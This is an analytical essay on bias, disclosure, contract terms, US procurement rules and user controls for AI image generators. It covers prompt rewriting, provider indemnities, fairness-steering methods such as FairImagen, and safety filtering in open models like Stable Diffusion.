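| The world's population | About as many men as women, with Japanese people making up less than 2% | The result would look wrong to almost anyone in Japan |
| Equal shares | Half men and half women, with every racial group equally common | The result depends on how someone defines the groups |

Developers choose and filter the training data, so leaving it alone isn't neutral. OpenAI's filter for sexual images had made DALL·E 2 more likely to depict chief executives as men before anyone rewrote a prompt.

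Matching the workforce doesn't suit every purpose, even though it sounds more objective. If 10% of Japan's nurses were men (an invented figure), a generator that matched this would show at least one man in about 34% of batches of four pictures. That might suit a documentary maker, while a hospital trying to recruit more men might want them in half its pictures, and both users could type the same prompt.

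Equal shares can produce even stranger results. OpenAI's 2025 evaluation sorted people into seven racial groups, so with equal shares only one in seven nurses pictured in Japan would look East Asian. If OpenAI had counted East Asian and Southeast Asian people as one group, their combined share would fall from two in seven to one in six, even though Japan's population was the same.

OpenAI's entropy score is highest when a generator shows each group equally often and lowest when it shows only one, as when it draws every nurse in Japan as East Asian. Yet for "The founding fathers", OpenAI counts a complete lack of variation as success. The formula can't determine whether "a nurse in Japan" should be treated the same way, so someone has to decide. OpenAI recognises part of the problem, saying that its figures don't imply a single correct balance.

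Its stated targets have also changed. In 2022 it aimed to reflect the world's population, and in 2023 a broad range of identities. By 2025 it hoped eventually to match pictures from vague prompts to the user's location. Someone in Osaka who typed just "a nurse" would then probably get a Japanese one, which seems sensible, but a local target can still leave out local minorities. The woman from Bangladesh whom Ghosh and colleagues interviewed might see more women than before and still find nobody from her Indigenous community. Letting users choose the target would avoid some of these problems, if they did so.

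### Hidden and disclosed rewriting

Part of the objection to rewriting prompts is about doing it secretly. A user who doesn't know that the system added "Filipino" to a prompt can't remove the word, and may blame the image model or their own phrasing for the result.

A provider can disclose rewriting in general terms, as OpenAI did when it announced the change to DALL·E 2. The public then knows that the practice exists, but users can't tell which of their pictures it affected. Showing the full rewritten prompt next to the picture is much more useful. The person who wanted potato kings could see where the extra people had come from, delete them from the prompt and try again.

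It is reasonable to hide prompt changes made for safety, because a user who saw the new wording would know exactly what to get around. DALL·E 3's rewriting also protected public figures, and in one of OpenAI's examples it changed "Kim Jong-un on a beach in Hawaii" to "A political leader on a beach in Hawaii". This argument has little force for changes to gender or ethnicity, which users are free to specify anyway.

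Disclosure also has limits. Many users will never read the longer prompt, and the default will still determine what their pictures look like. If a developer trains a model on different examples to make its pictures more varied, there may be no rewritten prompt to show. In that case, a provider can at most publish what it trained the model to do and who appears in the model's pictures.

### The US order on "woke AI"

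On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that makes disclosure important for companies selling AI to the US government. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) gives a failure like Gemini's as one reason for the order, stating that "one major AI model" changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings when users asked for images. It also includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" in the ideology it is meant to keep out of federal AI.

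The order sets two conditions for large language models (LLMs) that federal agencies buy. The models must answer factual questions truthfully, and their developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgments into the outputs unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end ...". A federal employee who asks for a racially mixed team of nurses has prompted that choice, so the developer complies with the order by providing it. If the employee asks only for "nurses" and hidden instructions add the mix, the developer would find it harder to show that it complied. The order allows developers to meet this condition by disclosing the system prompt or similar documents, so disclosing the rewriting is safer for them than hiding it.

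The rule applies only to what developers do intentionally. A model that draws nearly all chief executives as white men because of its training data would not obviously break the rule, but instructions to correct that pattern might. This is an odd way to pursue accuracy, since the uncorrected pictures may be further from the real workforce than the corrected ones.

The order cites image failures as justification, but it doesn't clearly cover image generators. It defines an LLM as a model that generates "natural-language responses", which would exclude a system that returns only pictures, and it left the treatment of other models to the White House budget office. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by that office's director (Vought, 2025), made the requirements binding for LLMs and let each agency decide whether to apply them to other models.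 When agencies decide what documents to request from sellers of image, voice and multimodal tools, they must use the guidance "where practicable".

A chatbot that also generates images is harder to classify. Vought's memo covers any LLM that an agency buys, for any use, which would seem to include one that rewrites prompts. It is less certain that the finished picture counts as one of that model's outputs. Agencies that want more information may ask sellers for system prompts and bias test results, which would give them more than OpenAI's 2026 system cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 give the public. The memo expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

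The General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for much of the government, issued an AI contract clause that took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the final clause drops the draft's ban on "partisan or ideological judgments" and instead requires "reasonable efforts" to make a model respond factually. The government may still test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content". The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* explains that the clause covers chatbots and other products in which an LLM is a material feature, if they handle government data. An image generator inside such a chatbot could therefore be covered, but a stand-alone one with no LLM would not be.

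The Pentagon has kept closer to the original wording. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that a memo of 20 October 2026 calls compliance with the White House directives mandatory and supplies template contract language, though each part of the department may adapt that language to the risks of a particular purchase. None of these rules controls what a provider shows its private customers, and the order says the government should be hesitant to regulate how AI models work in the private market.

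## Disclaimers, terms of use and indemnities

Prompt rewriting keeps the provider in charge of who appears in a picture, but contracts mostly shift responsibility to users. Parraga and colleagues wanted OpenAI to warn users about its models' biases and let them decide what was fair. The terms of use that people accept when they open an account already contain a warning of sorts.

Providers use disclaimers, terms of use and indemnities, often in the same document. In a disclaimer, the provider warns that pictures may be wrong or offensive and makes no promises about their quality, leaving the user to check them. The terms of use are the contract for the whole service. In them, the user promises to act lawfully and may also promise to repay the provider's losses if someone sues over a picture. In an indemnity from the provider, the provider promises to pay the customer's losses from certain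 legal claims, usually about copyright.

### What users agree to

OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) cover individuals who use ChatGPT outside the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover individuals and companies. Grok's current consumer terms, SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), name SpaceX Super Intelligence as the provider, but the April version, xAI's *Terms of Service* (2026), named xAI. Google (2026) has general terms for its American users, and Adobe (2026) has specific terms for its generative tools, including the image generator Firefly.

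| Provider and date of terms | Who owns the picture | Who answers for it | Who repays whose losses | Limit on what the provider pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 1 January 2026 | The user | The user | Business users repay OpenAI | $100 or a year's fees, whichever is greater |
| Midjourney, 27 May 2026 | The user, but companies with revenue above $1 million need a costlier plan | The user | All users repay Midjourney | A year's fees |
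| SpaceXSI, 27 October 2026 | The user | The user | All users repay SpaceXSI | $100 or the fees paid, whichever is greater |
| Google, 30 July 2026 | Google claims no ownership | The user, who must respect the law and other people's rights | Business users repay Google if they break the law or the terms | $200 or a year's fees, whichever is greater |
| Adobe, 23 April 2026 | The picture counts as the user's content | The user | Adobe repays some business customers for some claims | $10,000 per picture or claim that its indemnity covers |

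These limits apply only as far as the law allows. Under them, someone who had paid Midjourney $120 over the past year could claim at most $120 from the company, however much an image had harmed them.

The terms give users both ownership of their images and responsibility for them, which seems unfair given the rights that providers keep. Midjourney takes a permanent licence to display and distribute its users' images, which are public by default and open to other users to remix. SpaceXSI takes a similar licence "for any purpose". Either company may therefore publish an image for which the user alone has accepted responsibility.

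People who use Grok inside the social network X are subject to its terms instead. Since 15 January 2026, those terms have made users responsible for their prompts and the resulting outputs as well as their posts, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*.

### Warnings as a remedy for bias

All five providers warn users that images may be unsuitable, but the warnings are vague. OpenAI mentions "incomplete, incorrect, or offensive" results, and Google notes that some content may not suit everyone. The business version of SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) has the most direct wording. It adds "biased" to a list of possible faults and makes the customer responsible for judging each result before relying on it.

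Users can't learn from these terms which way a generator is biased. A useful warning would include examples like those from Balestri's audit, in which GPT Image 1.5 usually drew a man for "a human being" and a woman for "someone". Users would then know which prompts to change. A warning that results may be offensive mainly helps the provider if someone complains.

Even a specific warning works only if people act on it. In the invented example of prompt rewriting, 5% of the people the model drew by default were women, and software that caught 90% of prompts raised this to 43%. If a warning led users to add a gender to 10% of prompts, and half of those asked for a woman, the share would be only 9%. Users would have to change about 59% of their prompts to reach even 30%. Small print is unlikely to persuade them to do that, and users who are happy with the default have no reason to.

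Parraga and colleagues also wanted providers to teach users how to write better prompts. In *Prompting Away Stereotypes?*, generators responded very differently to requests for more varied people, so providers would have to tailor this advice to each generator and test it again with each new version.

The researchers in that study changed the prompts themselves, so the study can't show how many ordinary users would follow the advice. A provider could find out by showing the advice to a random half of its users and comparing who appears in the pictures each half downloads. It could also count how many extra attempts the advice led users to make.

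A warranty might be more effective than a warning. SpaceXSI promises business customers that its service will perform largely as its documentation describes. If it doesn't, the company must try to fix the fault or let the customer leave with a partial refund. If a provider's documentation stated how often its model drew women as engineers, a similar warranty might let customers hold the provider to that figure. The refund wouldn't compensate the women left out of the pictures, but it would give the provider a financial reason to keep its defaults as described.

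### The claims that providers promise to pay

Some providers offer paying business customers an indemnity that individuals don't get. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), SpaceXSI's business terms and Adobe's terms for Firefly each include one for some of these customers. Google Cloud, which sells Google's AI models to businesses, lists Imagen among the services its indemnity covers. Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples* reproduces part of Google's clause.

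| Provider | Customers covered | Claims covered | Some of the exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 13 November 2026 | Users of its programming interface, and of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare | Intellectual property | The customer should have known that the picture infringed, ignored safety features or altered the picture; trademark claims over use in trade |
| SpaceXSI, 27 October 2026 | Business customers | Intellectual property | Prompts that deliberately or recklessly sought an infringing picture; free and trial services; products that the customer built on the service |
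| Adobe, 23 April 2026 | Certain Creative Cloud plans for teams and enterprises | Copyright, trademark, publicity and privacy | Claims that arise from changes to the picture, other material combined with it, or the context of its use |
| Google Cloud, undated | Paying customers of the listed services | Intellectual property | Use after notice of a claim; trademark claims over use in trade |

None of these indemnities covers a claim that a picture is defamatory or that it stereotypes a group. Adobe's comes closest to protecting against claims by people in the pictures, because it covers publicity rights, which let people control the commercial use of their names and faces. If Firefly happened to draw a recognisable actor in an advertisement, Adobe might pay the actor's claim against the customer, up to $10,000. It wouldn't pay if the customer had uploaded a photograph that would have caused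 the claim on its own.

The protection can also change with the product or model. Adobe's *PSLT* (2025), the licensing terms for Adobe Express with Firefly, adds patents to the list. For other companies' models offered inside Adobe's products, Adobe's *PSLT* (2026) covers only patents, copyright, moral rights and similar rights. A designer who switches to one of those models may lose cover for a claim over somebody's face.

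Providers have a sensible economic reason to cover copyright claims. Google Cloud tells customers that it will cover claims arising from either the finished output or the data Google used for training. Google chose that data and its customers can't inspect it, so Google is better placed to prevent copying. Businesses also know that copyright owners sue, so they have reason to ask for protection before they buy.

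The first half of this argument applies equally to bias, since the developer also chose the data behind a stereotype. The second half doesn't, because contracts reflect the losses that the two parties expect to bear themselves. A group that a model leaves out of its pictures seldom has a legal claim serious enough to concern a company's lawyers, so customers have little reason to demand an indemnity against it.

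### An advertisement that goes wrong

Suppose a small travel agency publishes a generated advertisement for beach holidays. The picture shows the local people as grinning servants beside a cartoon animal that looks exactly like a film studio's protected character. The studio's claim costs $60,000, including legal fees. The agency spends another $15,000 to replace the advertisement and loses $25,000 in bookings after people complain about the servants. The figures are invented.

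The studio would probably pursue the agency first. Terms.Law's *When AI Outputs Infringe, Who's On The Hook?* (2025) explains that whoever publishes or profits from an infringing picture is usually the first to be pursued, and can be liable for copyright infringement without knowing that the picture infringes. What happens next depends on which account the agency used.

With an individual ChatGPT account, the agency would pay the whole $100,000. If the studio also sued OpenAI, the agency might have to repay OpenAI's losses, because OpenAI requires this of businesses that use the service under its individual terms. Midjourney's terms would have much the same result. A small company might choose ChatGPT Business instead, but OpenAI doesn't list it among the plans that include the indemnity for pictures.

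With ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI might pay the studio's $60,000, but it could refuse because anyone at the agency should have recognised a famous character. If the studio claimed infringement of its trademark as well as its copyright, OpenAI's indemnity wouldn't cover the trademark claim, because an advertisement is a use in trade. The indemnity is therefore most useful when a picture copies something obscure that the customer could hardly have recognised.

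On an eligible plan, Adobe would pay at most $10,000, leaving the agency to pay the other $90,000. Adobe might pay nothing if the claim arose from something the agency had added. OpenAI's May 2025 business agreement put no cap on its indemnity, but a new version took effect in January 2026, according to ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks changes in contracts.

Grok's business terms could leave each side expecting the other to pay. SpaceXSI promises to cover claims that a customer's authorised use of the service infringes intellectual property. The customer promises to cover claims that its distribution of a picture infringes intellectual property, and claims that wouldn't have arisen without its particular prompt. Both promises could cover the studio's claim. The customer's promise could also cover almost any claim over a picture, since there would be no picture without a prompt.

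No provider would pay the $40,000 that the agency lost because of the servants in its advertisement, because indemnities cover other people's legal claims rather than the customer's own lost business. The people the picture demeans get nothing either. It is reasonable for the agency to bear this loss, since someone there saw and approved the advertisement. But if the generator draws similar servants for hundreds of other travel agencies, each bears its own loss and none can retrain the model, while the company that could retrain it bears no loss under any of these contracts.

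### People who never agreed to the terms

A provider can use its terms to make users promise that they have the depicted person's consent. Midjourney requires permission from anyone shown in a picture that a user uploads for editing, and OpenAI forbids reproducing a person's likeness without express consent. A man who uploads a woman's photograph for editing without her consent breaks these promises, but he made them to the company, not to her. Midjourney's terms confer no benefits on third parties except where expressly stated, and Google's terms give them no legal rights. She probably could not sue him for breaking the terms, even though the consent rules exist largely to protect people in her position.

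SpaceXSI goes further by requiring users whose content includes someone's face to grant the company the right to use that face too, and to promise that they have the person's consent. A user can't give away another person's rights, so if the promise is false, the company has no permission from that person.

A contract between the user and the provider can't take away the legal claims of someone harmed by an image. Midjourney tells users who harm someone that "we will not be involved", but that person could still sue the company if the law gave her a claim against it. The user's promise to repay Midjourney would matter only afterwards. If she won $50,000 from the company and the user had only $1,000, Midjourney could recover at most $1,000 from the user. This is Shavell's judgment-proof problem again, with the provider now the unpaid creditor.

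It is less clear what happens when the depicted woman has an account of her own. SpaceXSI requires users to bring disputes over content in one of two Texas counties, "whether your or others' User Content" is at issue. Users also agree not to join a class action. Unless the company was grossly negligent or acted wilfully, they accept the limit of $100 or the fees paid, and the company excludes damages for emotional or reputational harm. Read literally, these terms could mean that a woman who once signed up to ask Grok for a recipe has accepted all this for a sexual image that a stranger made of her. A court might well refuse to apply the terms that way, and some places have laws that override them, but she might have to win that argument before her complaint about the image was heard.

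Private contracts don't bind prosecutors either. *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, the German scholars' analysis of child sexual abuse material, argued in January 2026 that forbidding illegal use in the terms doesn't free a provider from criminal liability. A ban could count against a company that did nothing to enforce it, since it is evidence that the company foresaw the abuse.

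### What terms of use are good for

Terms of use are still useful, first because they tell users what is prohibited. Midjourney lists ten short rules in plain language, including rules against adult content, gore and deceiving people. A careless user who reads them may stop, and one who doesn't read them can hardly complain that being banned was arbitrary. The rules will do little to deter someone who already knows they are doing wrong.

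Terms of use also let a provider close accounts without breaking its own contract. OpenAI may suspend someone whose use could harm the company, its users "or anyone else", which includes a depicted person who has never used ChatGPT. That person can't enforce the terms but can complain, and the terms give OpenAI clear grounds to act. OpenAI, SpaceXSI and Google all let users appeal, which matters because automated checks make mistakes. Google also promises advance notice where reasonably possible, unless this would cause harm or compromise an investigation. Midjourney reserves the right to ban anyone for any reason.

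Closing accounts may deter some people better than a lawsuit would. In the earlier invented example, a malicious user's expected cost from being sued was 2. If a provider caught one abusive user in five, and losing the account cost him 20, his expected cost from a ban would be 4. If he could replace the account for 1, the expected cost would fall to 0.2. Bans therefore deter people who have paid for a subscription or built up years of work much more than people who can sign up again with a new email address. Providers can also sue users who break their terms, as xAI has done with one user. The developer of an open model can put similar rules in its licence but cannot enforce them by closing accounts.

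A provider can also use its contracts to set rules for people it never deals with directly. SpaceXSI requires business customers to impose rules at least as protective as its own on their products' users, and to suspend offenders promptly when it reasonably asks. A company that builds a photo-editing app on Grok therefore has a reason to watch its own users.

But enforcing terms requires evidence, and under its business terms SpaceXSI deletes much of it for the pictures where it matters most. Business customers must send personal data, which would usually include recognisable photographs, through a special channel. SpaceXSI deletes everything sent this way within an hour of processing, and keeps no logs of the content even for safety or legal purposes. This protects the privacy of the people in the photographs, and SpaceXSI may still be able to check each request as it arrives. But it can't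 check an account's past requests for repeated abuse, and if a lawyer for a woman shown in a picture demanded the prompt and the original upload, SpaceXSI could not supply them. She would have to get them from the business whose app made the picture, if that business had kept them.

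## User settings and open models

Terms of use make users responsible for their pictures without giving them any more control over the generator. A provider could also hand over some control through settings, such as a switch for adult content or a choice of the mix of people shown when a prompt leaves gender or ethnicity open. Open models give users the most control, because users have the whole model on their own computers and can run it without anyone's permission.

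Parraga and colleagues wanted each user to decide what counts as a fair picture. That does little good unless the controls reliably make the generator follow the user's decision.

### Asking the model to be fair

The simplest control is an extra sentence in the prompt. Bansal, Yin and colleagues tested sentences that state a principle without naming a group (*How well can Text-to-Image Generative Models understand Ethical Natural Language Interventions?*, 2022). For example, they added "if all individuals can be a doctor irrespective of their gender" to "a photo of a doctor". They generated nine images per prompt with each of three early models, including Stable Diffusion.

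People then judged the pictures of doctors and police officers. With the plain prompts, the more common gender made up about 91% of the people Stable Diffusion drew. Adding the sentence about gender lowered this to 84%, but adding "if honesty is the best policy", which has nothing to do with gender, lowered it to about 77%. With only two jobs and so few pictures, much of the apparent improvement could be chance. The judges also considered only three of every nine pictures good with the sentence about gender, compared with 8.5 without it. Bansal and colleagues don't claim that the technique effectively reduces bias in practice.

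### Setting a target mix

*Fair Diffusion* (Friedrich, Brack and colleagues, 2023) steers the model during image generation without changing the prompt. The user fills in a table of instructions, such as "firefighter: half women". When a prompt mentions a firefighter, the software chooses a gender at random, with equal odds. As the model removes noise from the image, the software pushes it towards "female person" and away from "male person", or the reverse. A user who wants a 70/30 split can change the odds.

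They tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with 150 occupations. Without steering, the model exaggerated the gender skew of its training data for 56% of the occupations. Steering brought the typical occupation within four percentage points of an even split, whether its images had mostly shown men or women before. "Dishwasher" was an exception, partly because the model tended to draw the appliance.

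Choosing gender by coin toss works well over hundreds of pictures but not over four, which would all show the same gender one time in eight. *FairGen* (Kang, Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues, 2025) instead keeps track of the results of earlier prompts. If similar prompts have mostly produced men so far, the software steers the next picture towards a woman.

FairGen also did better than Fair Diffusion on long, realistic prompts, reducing gender bias by 68.5%. Fair Diffusion reduced it by less than 3% on these prompts, compared with about 35% on simple ones. The long prompts came from a collection that FairGen's developers generated with a language model and then checked. They trained part of their system on other prompts from the same collection, which probably helped it. The memory also has to store a numerical version of what people typed, which the developers acknowledge may violate privacy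 terms.

Retraining is another option. In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) trained a model to draw 75% young and 25% old people while balancing gender and race. Retraining suits a developer or a large business better than an individual, since a different mix requires more training.

### FairImagen step by step

*FairImagen* (Fu, Brown and colleagues, 2025) intervenes between the prompt and the image model. A text encoder first turns the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the model works from that vector. The vector for "a firefighter" also contains some of the encoder's association between firefighters and men.

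To find that association, the researchers collected a small set of prompts that mention a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and compared their vectors. This gave them the directions that separate women from men. They then calculated a matrix $P$ that removes as much of those directions as possible while keeping the rest of the meaning. After that, each request goes through four steps:

1. The encoder turns "a firefighter" into a vector $E$.
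2. FairImagen calculates $E' = PP^{\top}E$, which takes out most of the information about gender.
3. It adds a random nudge, $E'' = E' + \epsilon\,\delta\,\nu$. Here $\nu$ is the direction associated with one gender, $\delta$ is a random size based on the example prompts, and $\epsilon$ sets the overall strength.
4. Stable Diffusion 3 draws the picture from the altered vector.

Suppose, for simplicity, that the vector had only two numbers, 5 for firefighting and 3 for maleness. Step 2 would change (5, 3) to (5, 0). Step 3 might then produce (5, 2) for one picture and (5, −2) for the next. Without step 3, the people can look too neutral, such as a man with feminine features.

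The researchers tested 100 jobs with 12 pictures each. If $p$ is the share of women, their fairness score for gender works out as

$$F = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

so it is 1 for an even split and 0 if everyone has the same gender. The average share of the more common gender is then $1 - F/2$.

| Method | Gender fairness | Share of the more common gender | Match to the prompt | Image quality |
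|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 0.167 | 92% | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| Adding a line such as "Please avoid gender bias" | 0.292 | 85% | 0.755 | 0.601 |
| FairImagen | 0.560 | 72% | 0.771 | 0.541 |
| Separate prompts naming women and men | 0.732 | 63% | 0.766 | 0.586 |

FairImagen more than tripled the fairness score while reducing how well pictures matched the prompt by about 2% and image quality by 6%. That is a good tradeoff, although the pictures for a typical job were still far from evenly split. The score for race rose less, from 0.193 to 0.389, and correcting race and gender together made backgrounds and styles less consistent.

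Naming women in half the prompts and men in the other half worked better than FairImagen. Fu and colleagues treat this as an upper limit because someone has to write the prompts by hand, but a provider's rewriting software can do much the same automatically. FairImagen's advantage was with prompts that imply a gender. For "a middle ages blacksmith", the prompts that named a gender produced some women, while FairImagen drew mostly men. A method like FairImagen could have helped Google in early 2024.

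### What commercial products let users set

Steering, retraining and altering vectors all require access to the model's internals, which companies that sell hosted generators rarely give their customers. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) promotes more precise editing, a sketching tool and help with structuring prompts, but has no section on choosing who appears by default. Users can specify the people they want or edit the result, but they have to correct each picture separately.

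Companies have put more effort into settings for adult content. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced an "adult mode" for ChatGPT in October 2025. The company delayed it twice and then shelved it indefinitely after objections from staff, advisers and investors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026) reported that OpenAI wanted to first research the effects of sexually explicit chats and emotional attachment. The mode still had no launch date in September 2026, according to the Brazilian newspaper Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026). The news site Parameter reported that the mode covered only text, so it would have done little for people who wanted explicit pictures. xAI's Grok, by contrast, has had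 an adult mode.

OpenAI introduced a stricter setting for teenagers that users don't choose themselves. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (August 2026) explains that the company automatically moves people into the teen version if they say they are 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. *OpenAI为ChatGPT新增自动年龄检测，未满18岁用户将自动开启青少年模式* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, lists the signals the software uses, including the topics people discuss, when and how often they use ChatGPT, and how old the account is. Its estimate can override the date of birth a user gave. An adult misclassified as a teenager can send a live selfie or identity document to Persona, an outside company, to have the restrictions lifted.

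Checking users' ages is a sensible way to decide who should see gore or erotica, though some adults will object to showing a company their passport. It doesn't help the person depicted, because a user can prove he is 35 whether or not the woman in his uploaded photograph agreed to a sexual picture. OpenAI's opt-out list is closer to a setting that she controls, but she has to know about it.

### When everyone picks their own mix

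Giving users a choice works best for bias, because reasonable people want different mixes of groups in their images for different purposes. Friedrich and colleagues point out that someone may even want to over-represent a group, for instance in an advertisement meant to draw attention to discrimination. A provider that offered such a setting wouldn't have to decide which users were right.

A provider that offered users a setting to reduce stereotypes would still have to choose the default. People tend to leave software settings unchanged, and there is little public evidence on how many users of image generators would change one. The few who did would probably be those who already cared about stereotypes. Once their own pictures improved, they might stop complaining, and the provider would be under less pressure to fix the default for everyone else.

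Some users would also choose a worse mix of people. Friedrich and colleagues concede that their method could be used to make a model's pictures more biased and less varied. This objection is weak when someone makes pictures for themselves, because they could just as easily type "a male engineer". It is stronger when one person sets the mix for others. If a company builds a generator into its recruitment software and sets engineers to 100% men, its customers may never learn why the pictures of engineers show no women.

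Users of the setting can't see the combined effect of everyone's choices. People make billions of images a week with OpenAI's models, and only OpenAI can count who appears in them. It could use a memory like FairGen's to keep the overall mix at a target, but it can't fully guarantee that mix while letting users choose freely. Suppose OpenAI wanted half of all generated engineers to be women, and a fifth of the pictures went to users who had asked for men only. Women would then have to make up 62.5% of the engineers in everyone else's pictures.

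### Models that run on the user's own computer

Stability AI, a London company, released Stable Diffusion on 22 August 2022. Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022) noted that the code and trained weights were public, and that the model could run on most recent consumer hardware. A hosted generator's checks run on the provider's servers, where users can't change them. With a downloaded model, any filter runs on the user's own machine, so the user can replace or delete it without the developer knowing.

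The developers therefore relied on a licence, the *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022), whose stated aim is "both the open and responsible downstream use" of the model. It prohibits uses that break the law, exploit or harm children, defame or harass people, spread falsehoods to hurt someone, or discriminate against people over legally protected characteristics. Anyone who passes on the model or a modified version must impose the same restrictions. The licence also makes users accountable for the images they generate and for how those images are later used.

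Stability AI's founder, Emad Mostaque, took the same view in public, saying that people were responsible for whether they used the technology ethically and legally. A column in the Taipei Times (2022) reported his argument that a handful of technology firms shouldn't control AI, and that fake images would spread anyway, so people would have to get used to them. The column replied that Photoshop might make a better fake, but Stable Diffusion was free and needed much less skill.

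Mostaque's first argument is a good one against letting a few companies decide what everybody may draw. But by publishing the weights, Stability AI also gave up most of its ability to prevent abuse, without the consent of the people depicted. A licence does little to protect them. It works well on a design studio that has lawyers and a reputation, but it hardly restrains an anonymous man at home, because the developer can't see him and would have to sue him to enforce it.

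Casper, Christoffersen and Yew argued in 2022 that the developers share responsibility for the harm because they could have foreseen that their efforts to prevent misuse would fail. They blamed OpenAI as well as Stability AI, since several copycat models had followed its publication of DALL·E 2. The case against OpenAI is weaker, as it kept its own weights private. Very little research would be safe to publish if publication made a company responsible for every imitation.

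Stability AI soon took back some of the decisions. For Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, it filtered sexual images out of the training data, though some may have remained. According to Fortune (2022), Mostaque told users that the company had to block images of either children or pornography, because a model that could generate both was too dangerous. Some users called this censorship. They were right that the company had made a choice about content for them, but preventing sexual images of children was a very strong reason to make it.

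In a statement to Congress in May 2023, Stability AI (2023) still described its models as open "to promote access for all", subject to what it called an ethical use licence. On its current safety page, *Stable Safety*, the company says the licence for its most capable models prohibits "unlawful or exploitative use", and argues that openness lets researchers and authorities inspect how a model works. This is a benefit, especially for studying bias. Friedrich and colleagues could trace Stable Diffusion's stereotypes to its training data only because the data was public.

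### What open models refuse

In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) tested ten Stable Diffusion models, the five most downloaded from each of the model-sharing sites Hugging Face and Civitai. They made 24,000 images from prompts that asked for nudity, sexual acts, violence or compromising scenes with public figures. None of the models refused a prompt. On average, a commercial classifier rated 35.5% of a model's images as safe, and the share ranged from 18% for Epic Realism to 55% for Stable Diffusion 3.

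A "safe" rating here may only mean that the model failed to draw what the prompt asked for. The pictures of celebrities, for instance, were mostly harmless because they were unrealistic or nobody could recognise the person. That was in 2024, and Schneider and Hagendorff warned that it could change as models improved. The models also added bias to the harmful images the researchers requested. Black people made up about 12% of the people in the images overall but about 25% of those in pictures of gang violence, although the prompts didn't mention race.

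Open models can be made less permissive. *Ethical-Lens* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2024) presents a set of checks that anyone can add to an open model with a few lines of code. One part rewrites the prompt, and another inspects the finished picture and edits or regenerates it if necessary. On about 1,000 harmful prompts, the unprotected models blocked nothing and DALL·E 3 blocked about 10%. With the checks added, Stable Diffusion XL also blocked about 10% and got a slightly better safety score than DALL·E 3. Its pictures matched the prompts about 9% less well, which is partly intended when the prompts are harmful.

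A school that runs an open model for its pupils has strong reason to install a filter like this, but someone who wants to make a fake nude from a stranger's photograph will leave it out. Filters that users control therefore protect people from careless users and from the model's mistakes, but do almost nothing against malicious users.

### The people who adapt open models

Most people who use an open model don't use the developer's original version. Hobbyists fine-tune it, retraining it on a small set of pictures to get a particular style or subject, and share the result. For *Policy or Community?*, Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026) interviewed 19 such creators in the United States, 17 of whom had other full-time jobs.

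Fine-tuning can fix biases that prompting can't. One creator found that when he prompted Stable Diffusion XL with "Hanbok", the traditional Korean costume, it produced Japanese kimonos or something unrelated. He collected and labelled pictures of hanbok, then fine-tuned the model to draw it correctly. But fine-tuning can also enable a model to produce explicit images, even if the original developer removed such images from the training data.

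All 19 creators agreed that models for making child abuse images or realistic pictures of identifiable people cause harm once they are public, and 12 wanted sites to ban models capable of serious harm. Seven had reservations about strict rules. One, who made football memes, thought a ban on models of real people would be unfair to him. Another said that "ethics are boring" and that audiences wanted offensive pictures.

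The creators were also unsure what they could fairly be blamed for. They built on other people's models without having seen how those were trained, and they couldn't see how their own models were used once downloaded. One found pornography made with his model, a use he had never intended. A typical view was that creators should build a model safely and users should answer for what they do with it. That is reasonable up to a point, but several creators could check whether their model was safe only by trying some prompts or asking friends, neither of which is reliable.

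Licences don't settle who is responsible for a harmful image. A fine-tuned model inherits the licence of the model it came from, but creators often merge several models, some of which may already be merged. One interviewee said there were "no authentic models" on Civitai. Tracing a harmful image back through these merges to the person who made it possible would often be hopeless.

Kang, Lin and Hwang also showed the creators two tools that might help: a form for disclosing what a model is based on, and a visible mark on each picture identifying the model that made it. Many liked them, but often for reasons other than safety. Some hoped that disclosure would protect them from blame for other people's misuse, and some saw the mark as a logo that would bring them more followers. Others worried that the mark would annoy users or reveal private information, and three suggested letting users decide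 whether it appeared. An optional mark might still earn a creator some credit, but people making fake nudes would turn it off.

### Before release and after it

A developer has the most control over an open model before releasing it. It can filter and balance the training data, test the defaults and publish the results, or withhold a model it considers too dangerous. The model card for Stable Diffusion 2.1, as reproduced by Microsoft Azure, says that the developers filtered the training data to "partially mitigate" the problem of explicit images. It also warns that the model often defaults to white and Western cultures.

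A developer's early work on a model lasts better against bias than against abuse. If a released model draws a fair mix of chief executives, most people will leave it that way because they have no reason to change it. But someone who wants sexual images has a reason to retrain the model, or can download a version that somebody else has retrained.

Users can also choose an older model. Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 came out before Stability AI began filtering sexual images out of the training data, and both were still among the five most downloaded on Hugging Face in June 2024. The original download page for version 1.5 later disappeared, but this did not affect the copies people already had.

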